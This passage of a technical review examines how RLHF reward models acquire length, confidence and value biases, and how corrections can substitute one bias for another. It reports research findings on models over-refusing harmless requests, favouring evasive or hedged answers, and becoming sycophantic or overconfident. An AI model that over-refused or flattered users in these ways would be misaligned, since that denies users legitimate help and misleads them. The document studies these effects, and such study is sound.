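| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op (no real effect) | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

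Another category covers methods whose outcome depends on the audit set. The right-hand column includes changes in either direction, so a correction that also made the policy less sycophantic would count as a contaminated success. That label seems too harsh, and researchers using the table should record the direction of each change.

#### Why an audit can miss it

A simple example shows how another bias can take over. Suppose the reward is w·length + v·confidence, with both features in standard deviations and normally distributed among the starting policy's answers. If their correlation is c, optimal training raises average confidence by (v + c·w)/β. After researchers remove the length term, it rises by v/β. Removing length therefore changes confidence by

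−c·w/β.

With w = 0.2 and β = 0.1, removing the length preference raises confidence by 0.6 standard deviations if the correlation c between length and confidence is −0.3, leaves it unchanged if c = 0, and lowers it by 0.6 if c = 0.3. A negative correlation is plausible, because phrases such as "I'm not sure" make an answer longer and less confident. The length term had unintentionally favored these phrases by rewarding the length they add.

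Researchers can measure w and v on the audit set, but c depends on the starting policy, which may write very differently from the models in the audit set. Lamparth and colleagues use the same kind of example to prove that scores on an audit set can't identify a successful removal. They construct four starting policies for one reward model, one correction and one audit set. The audit results are identical for all four, even if researchers know the true quality of every audited answer. Yet one policy leads to a successful mitigation, one to a contaminated success, one to a bias substitution and one to an overcorrection.

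The theorem proves that such cases exist but not that they are common, so a benchmark could still predict the outcome for most policies that developers use. However, Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

The proof also needs an audit set that stays fixed while the starting policy changes. If researchers audit answers from the policy they plan to train, they can in principle calculate the outcome beforehand by weighting each answer to a prompt by exp(r/β). This works badly when β is low, because a few unusual answers receive almost all the weight. So the result applies to fixed benchmarks such as RewardBench, but doesn't rule out every test before training.

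Lamparth and colleagues prove that comparing the trained policies is enough to classify the outcome if researchers know the true quality of the answers and track all the relevant spurious features. Both conditions are hard to meet. If researchers use human ratings to measure true quality and padding impresses the raters, a policy that pads its answers will look better than it is. The framework also assumes that the targeted feature is spurious, so it can't show whether raters really want longer answers.

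#### A penalty on length

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward, and trained the policy four times at each penalty level.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
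| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open trivia questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline in both. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

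It's less clear that the policy became overconfident because the reward model scores confident answers higher. Accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by four, so most of the increase in overconfidence comes from the fall in accuracy. The length penalty may have led the policy to drop reasoning that helped it recall facts. Training on the penalty alone, without the reward model, would help distinguish these explanations. If confidence rose just as much, the reward model would not be needed to explain the increase.

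The experiment also did more than remove a length preference. Lamparth and colleagues chose fixed penalties instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length and subtracting that amount. Fein and colleagues found that recent reward models' scores correlated only weakly with length among answers to the same prompt, so the larger penalty may mostly have rewarded brevity. The result is a strong reason to be wary of crude penalties, but weaker evidence about the harm done by removing only the unwanted part of a preference.

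#### Corrections that reverse the bias

Lamparth and colleagues also retested the correction by Huang and colleagues on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four newer ones did so more strongly than before.

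The likely reason is that some questions need longer answers and also tend to get higher scores. The correction treats this difference between questions as a preference for length and subtracts it, which can leave a preference for shorter answers to the same question. Policy training and best-of-n compare answers to the same question, so the new bias affects both. In best-of-n tests, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one model.

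#### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases and found none with enough evidence to show a successful mitigation by their definition. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of a trained policy. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, which is what changed in the GRPO experiment.

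Sycophancy can also correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. Disagreeing politely probably takes more explanation. When the models were asked separately for a one-word verdict, the verdict had no reliable relationship with length.

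A length penalty could therefore encourage a model to agree with users. In the GRPO experiment, however, the rate at which the policy gave in to users did not change significantly. The correlation makes substitution possible, but whether it happens depends on the questions and the rest of the reward.

### What choices between answers can't identify

If length and useful information always rose together in the training pairs, more pairs could not show whether raters wanted length or information. Real datasets provide a little evidence because they include some long answers with little content and some short ones with a lot. To use it, researchers would have to measure everything in an answer that raters might value, and a preference for any useful content they missed could look like a preference for length.

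Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen reward models that predicted people's choices almost equally well overall but made different errors on long and short answers. When the models labelled the pairs for DPO, one led to answers averaging 254 tokens and the other to answers averaging 174.

Researchers can learn more by changing the answers themselves. The rewritten pairs that Kim and colleagues produced are suitable for this, but people would have to check that the content is the same and then judge the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected such judgments, but for only 100 length pairs, and there was little agreement among raters. A larger test could start with answers of several lengths, add information to one copy of each and padding to another, and measure how often people choose each version.

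Raters would also need to compare answers from policies trained with and without the length preference. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies, using best-of-n or short training runs, and reporting length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. If raters still preferred the longer answers after checking the facts, and the answers were equally accurate and confident, their preference would be hard to dismiss as an artifact of training.

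## What each explanation implies for a model's values

A preference about style is only sometimes a preference about values. If someone asks how many grams there are in an ounce, a padded answer takes a few seconds longer to read than a plain one. People who disagree about politics, religion or acceptable risk would have no reason to disagree about which is better. A reward model that favours the padded answer has a length bias but does not favour one group's values over another's.

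The length of a response can reflect a value judgment when the added words matter much more to some users than to others. In the painkiller example, the sentence about kidney disease is useless to most readers but could spare a few of them serious harm. Including it puts the safety of those few ahead of the convenience of the rest.

The value is easier to see in refusals, because a model that refuses puts avoiding harm above the user's freedom to decide. Presenting both sides also means taking a position, since someone first has to judge that the question is contested. The format suits the question of how many immigrants a country should admit, but it would mislead users about whether vaccines cause autism. Fisher (2025) lists refusal, avoidance and "reasonable pluralism" as different ways for a model to approximate political neutrality. They give the user very different answers, so a developer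 who wants a neutral model still has to choose among them.

Users may well want this kind of hedging. Stanford's business school describes a study in which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 24 language models 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 people in the United States judge the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent, people saw less slant, and Republicans were modestly more interested in using the models.

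In PRISM, answers that declined to express opinions on controversial topics did worse, which seems to show the opposite. But people who dislike hearing that a chatbot has no opinion may still welcome a fair description of the disagreement. The questions in the political study mostly involved trade-offs that facts can't settle, so its result doesn't support ambivalence about facts.

### The direction and the size of a tilt

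If a model does lean toward some values, it would help to know whether the developer should change the data or the training. One argument separates the two:

1. Policy training makes an answer more likely, compared with the starting model, when the reward model scores it higher.
2. The scores depend on the labels, and so on the raters' taste and their guidelines. Where the labels don't settle a question, the scores depend on the base model, the language model from which developers built the reward model.
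3. The strength of optimization determines how far the policy moves toward high-scoring answers, but it doesn't change which answers score higher.
4. Changing the training algorithm alone therefore changes how large a tilt becomes, and not which way it leans.

For two answers to one prompt, the third premise follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which raises the odds of the higher-scoring answer at every β. With many answers it is less secure. Let s = 1/β be the strength of optimization, and let f be a feature of the answer, such as 1 if it supports a policy and 0 if it opposes it. Differentiating the formula gives

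dE[f]/ds = Cov(f, r),

where the average and the covariance are over the answers that the policy gives at strength s. If f is the reward itself, the right-hand side is a variance, so stronger optimization never lowers the average reward. But a stance becomes more common only while it goes with higher rewards among the policy's current answers, and this can change as the policy moves.

Suppose the reward model scores most supportive answers a little above most opposing ones but gives one rare opposing answer a very high score.

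| Answer | Reward | Share before training | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the policy | 1 | 50% | 66% | 11% |
| Opposes it, ordinary | 0 | 49% | 24% | 1% |
| Opposes it, exceptional score | 3 | 1% | 10% | 88% |

With the same labels and reward model, moderate optimization makes the policy more supportive, while stronger optimization makes it oppose almost every time. This reversal depends on an answer with an extreme score. When the reward rises steadily with a feature, as in the straight-line reward for length, optimization pushes the policy in the same direction at every strength. So the argument is a reasonable rule for modest amounts of training, but it is unreliable once the policy has moved far enough to find unusual answers.

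### What the base model contributes

The second premise gives the base model a role that the usual description of reward models leaves out. Developers make a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and adjusting it to predict choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the base model's leanings survive that adjustment.

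Researchers used ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then used a psychological word list to sort the answers into agency (achievement and freedom, for example) and communion (love and friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

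These reward models also differed in their training data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical preference pairs and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed as the Llama version came to reward communion words more and the Gemma version agency words more, and stabilized about a third of the way through training. Since the same pairs moved the two models toward each other, labels can reduce a tendency inherited from the base model. Mitigating the difference took about 100,000 pairs in these experiments, and a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. A pair of reward models from other researchers kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

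The same lean appeared in the original language models' word probabilities, before any preference training. It can therefore affect a policy twice, through the starting probabilities and through the reward. If a policy starts out twice as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", and a reward model from the same family scores "Freedom" 0.1 higher, training at β = 0.1 raises the odds from 2 to about 5.4. A KL penalty doesn't correct the lean in the starting probabilities, because it keeps the policy close to them.

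Christian and colleagues tested reward models on one-word answers, which is a narrow test. They cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers, but they inferred the effect on chatbots from the highest-scoring words without training any chatbots. They also studied agency and communion, and their results don't show that a base model determines how highly a reward model scores long answers or refusals. They do show that two developers can use the same labels and get reward models with different values.

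### Labels about style leave room for other values

Ordinary preference data may contain little information about values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) estimated the stances in two widely used preference datasets and found only minor differences in stance between most preferred and rejected answers. The pairs differed mainly in verbosity, tone and writing style. If two answers take similar views of immigration but one is better written, a rater's choice between them gives the reward model plenty of evidence about writing quality but almost none about which views on immigration the rater prefers.

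The values then have to come from somewhere else. Bhatia and colleagues tracked them by asking models 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during training and having GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The largest changes came early in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On immigration, a small Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points when it was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points and its share of neutral ones hardly changed.

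The examples themselves had these leanings. 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers and tended to avoid taking sides. A model can therefore learn to avoid taking sides by copying another chatbot, even if no rater on the project likes neutral answers.

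Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal research update, reports a similar result for refusals. The researchers gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, then compared them with the released models. The two sets of models had very similar results on safety tests, including tests of how often they refused harmless requests that looked harmful.

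Reinforcement learning is an unlikely source of over-refusal in Gemini. The researchers don't extend this to other companies' models, and one reader objected that Google's reinforcement learning might just be bad at teaching safety. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the example answers from that of pretraining. Those answers may come from models that learned from preferences, in which case raters' choices would still matter indirectly.

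#### Style against values

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the values and style of answers independently. GPT-4o wrote answers reflecting opposite positions on items from the World Values Survey, such as the importance of God, and then rewrote them in different styles. Two Skywork reward models and four chatbots acting as judges chose between the answers. Without information about the user, the six models generally leaned toward secular values and moderately toward self-expression, which here means putting quality of life ahead of economic and physical security. Most also favoured verbose, formal answers, though Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. The paper is inconsistent about confident wording, attributing a preference for it to one model in its results and to five of the six in its discussion.

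The models then received a description of a user's values and preferred style, and had to choose between an answer with the right values in the wrong style and one with the right style but less fitting values. They chose the right style roughly two times out of three, an average margin of 33 percentage points. We would expect this from models that had learned mostly from choices about style. But the comparison may have been uneven, because Ghate and colleagues note that the answer with less fitting values was sometimes only more neutral, whereas the styles were opposites. The benchmark's 165,888 comparisons also come from just 24 questions.

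### Raters and the questions they answer

If raters' taste determines which way a model leans, different raters should produce a different lean. This is plausible for broad values. Ghate and colleagues grouped about 94,000 World Values Survey respondents by their answers. The models lean toward the secular, self-expressive group, which made up 29% of respondents, while the largest group, at 41%, held traditional values and put security first. However, Ghate and colleagues did not ask the models' raters about their values, so the lean could come from the raters, the pretraining text, or both.

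It is harder to predict how a change of raters would affect length. People in PRISM differed in how much they rewarded length, but differences between individuals don't show that recruiting in another country would change the average. Chen and colleagues also found little practical use for these individual differences. Information about a participant improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of the average participant. But they had a median of six conversations per person, too few to estimate anyone's taste well. Refusals vary much more between datasets, but the datasets differ in their rating tasks and requests as well as their raters.

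The wording of the rating question can also change what raters choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short stretches of a vehicle's route in a game that deducted points for moves and awarded them for coins. One stretch might collect more points while the other showed better decisions. Changing only the question's wording shifted choices toward the criterion the researchers wanted people to use, but the effect was statistically significant only for some criteria and some versions of the game. Training people to apply a criterion worked better, although in a follow-up some of that effect did not carry over to a new game.

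The researchers tried to change how people expressed their goals, not the goals themselves, so the experiment shows that labels can change direction while the underlying preference stays the same. Navigation games are very different from judging an answer about painkillers, and the size of the effect may not transfer. The closest parallel in language is Anthropic's harmlessness task, where asking raters for the more harmful answer probably produced labels that favoured evasion.

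Raters can also change their answers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they thought it should have. Such a rater might mark down a blunt answer even though they would prefer to receive it themselves.

### One dataset, three algorithms

Bhatia and colleagues tested the fourth step of the argument fairly directly. They trained models on the same preference data with PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and averages over each answer's length. The table shows the changes in supportive and opposing answers, in percentage points, after training on the UltraFeedback dataset.

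| Topic | PPO: support, oppose | DPO: support, oppose | SimPO: support, oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, +1 | +7, +6 | +11, 0 |
| Immigration | +11, 0 | +2, +10 | +18, −1 |
| Climate change | +20, −1 | +1, +10 | +27, −3 |

On immigration and climate change, PPO and SimPO made the models more supportive, while DPO mostly made them more opposed. This appears to contradict the claim that the algorithm can't change the direction of the shift. Unlike DPO, PPO learns from a separate reward model, so the two may have optimized different rewards. That can't fully explain the result, because SimPO has no separate reward model either and shifted the models the same way as PPO. Whatever the cause, a developer who switches algorithms would get the new direction.

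The changes are modest, and the table gives no margins of error for results that rest on 50 questions per topic, so I would not conclude much from DPO's ten points alone. The drop in neutral answers is more consistent, appearing in all nine cases and ranging from 5 to 24 points. Preference training made these models more likely to take a position, even though reward models have a reputation for favouring hedged answers. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which seems to understate the larger ones.

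The argument is better supported when the labels have a clear direction. In a second experiment, a language model wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and the researchers labelled either all the supportive answers or all the opposing ones as preferred. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15 and PPO left it unchanged. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model partway toward opposition. The labels determined the direction of any change here, but its size depended on the algorithm.

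Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and a smaller β did produce more change. With DPO they report more change at a larger β, although the formula for the optimal policy implies less. This could be because training stopped before reaching that policy, since β also scales DPO's updates. So in practice β does not reliably control even how far training shifts a model.

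A loss function can also bias a model without any preference data. GRPO's division by length, for example, favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones. I know of no evidence that this bias favours one set of values, but it could do so indirectly if answers that express certain values tend to be longer.

### Features that come along with others

A policy can acquire a tendency that no rater chose and that the reward model doesn't directly reward. For example, if the reward favours length, training will produce more two-sided answers when the policy's longer answers tend to present both sides, and more one-sided answers when they tend to argue for a position.

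The same mechanism causes the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe. It doesn't refute the argument, but it means that the direction of the change also depends on the starting policy. Two teams could train different chatbots against the same reward model and see opposite changes in a value that neither team was monitoring. One documented correlation of this kind is that answers that side with the user tend to be shorter.

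### Pooling raters who disagree

The argument treats "the labels" as if they had one direction, but raters often want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when something that affects the choices, such as the rater's identity, is missing from its input. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others:

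Borda(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

Borda count is an old voting rule that largely ignores how much people care. In an example from the paper, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of customers have high incomes, and that mentioning the grant lowers each high-income student's benefit by one unit and raises each low-income student's by 20. Mentioning it then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but customers prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons. Training at β = 0.1 divides the odds that the chatbot mentions the grant by 4 to the tenth power, about a million. Training could remove the sentence about kidney disease in the same way.

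Pooling can even reverse a majority's choice. Suppose raters compare three answers to a political question: one that takes a position, one that gives both sides and one that refuses. Of the raters, 60% rank them in that order, and 40% prefer both sides, then the refusal, then the position. If all pairs are equally common, the answer that takes a position wins 60% of its comparisons. The both-sides answer loses to it 60% of the time but always beats the refusal, so it wins 70%. The reward model will score the both-sides answer about 0.3 higher than the position, which corresponds to 58% of raters preferring it, although only 40% do. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of giving both sides rather than taking a position by about 21.

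Without refusals in the data, the reward model would have learned the opposite preference. Its preference therefore depended on which answers the developer happened to collect, and the both-sides answer won because it was a compromise that few raters disliked. The theorem assumes unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, and I have seen no evidence of this effect in a real chatbot. But it shows how a model could become noncommittal even though most raters prefer a clear answer.

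Disagreement among raters isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling gives the same ranking as average benefit if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary carelessness might roughly meet that condition, but a minority with a strong need doesn't. No method that uses only comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case, so a better loss function can't fully solve the problem without more information about who chose and how much they cared.

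In Anthropic's 2022 data, the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness followed different criteria, and the reward model had no information about which applied. Researchers trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. A model trained on both preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time.

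Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where the labels conflict. In one version, using the average of the range led to harmful choices 32% of the time, and using a value near the bottom reduced that to 13% with the same accuracy on helpfulness. Both methods used the same labels and trained model, so on about a fifth of these prompts the winning answer depended only on the rule for turning conflicting labels into one score. Using the low value is a sensible precaution against jailbreaks, but it is also a decision to favour caution wherever raters disagree.

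The argument about direction and size holds only in a weaker form. Labels usually determine the direction when they clearly favour one side. When the compared responses barely differ in values, or the labels conflict, the direction can come from the base model, the example answers, the pooling rule or the algorithm. This is more likely for values than for length, because preference data contain many clear choices about length and few about values.

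### Choosing a remedy

Each explanation recommends a different change, and a change that fits one can do nothing, or do harm, under another.

| Suspected source | Remedy | If the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' taste | Recruit other raters, or model groups separately | New raters repeat the tilt if the guidelines or the task produced it |
| Guidelines | Rewrite the instructions | Raters hide a real preference, and users like the answers less |
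| Reward model's errors | Use more varied data or a larger model, or remove the feature | A better model learns a real preference more exactly, and removing the feature makes answers worse |
| Base model or example answers | Change the base model or the examples | Preference training brings the tilt back if the labels contain it |
| Strong optimization | Raise β or stop earlier | The starting model's lean remains, and useful improvements shrink too |

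Recruiting other raters may change a model's values very little if their labels go into one pooled score. Adding low-income students to the college chatbot's raters would help only once they became a majority or the developer gave their choices more weight. New raters also wouldn't help much with a value on which the answers in each pair hardly differ. For such a value, developers need pairs designed to differ on it, like those in Bhatia and colleagues' second experiment, and someone has to decide which side the model should favor.

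New guidelines for raters can change behaviour quickly, and a developer may have good reason to overrule raters' taste on refusals. But the resulting labels are not evidence of what raters want. If a developer tells raters to reward balance and later finds that the reward model scores balanced answers higher, this shows only that the raters followed instructions.

If a model's values come from a shortcut the reward model learned, the natural remedy is a better reward model. That won't remove an unwanted value that raters share, or make it easier for a developer to choose between harm avoidance and autonomy. Removing a feature may also change a correlated one, which is harder to notice for values than for length because values can't be counted.

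Weakening the optimization takes the least work of any change, but it is also the easiest to misapply. Suppose a model has learned from another chatbot to give both sides on 80% of political questions, and the reward model mildly prefers answers that take a position, by 0.2 points. Training at β = 0.1 reduces the share of both-sides answers to 35%. If a developer blames the remaining ones on over-optimization and weakens the optimization by raising β to 1, the share will rise to 77%.
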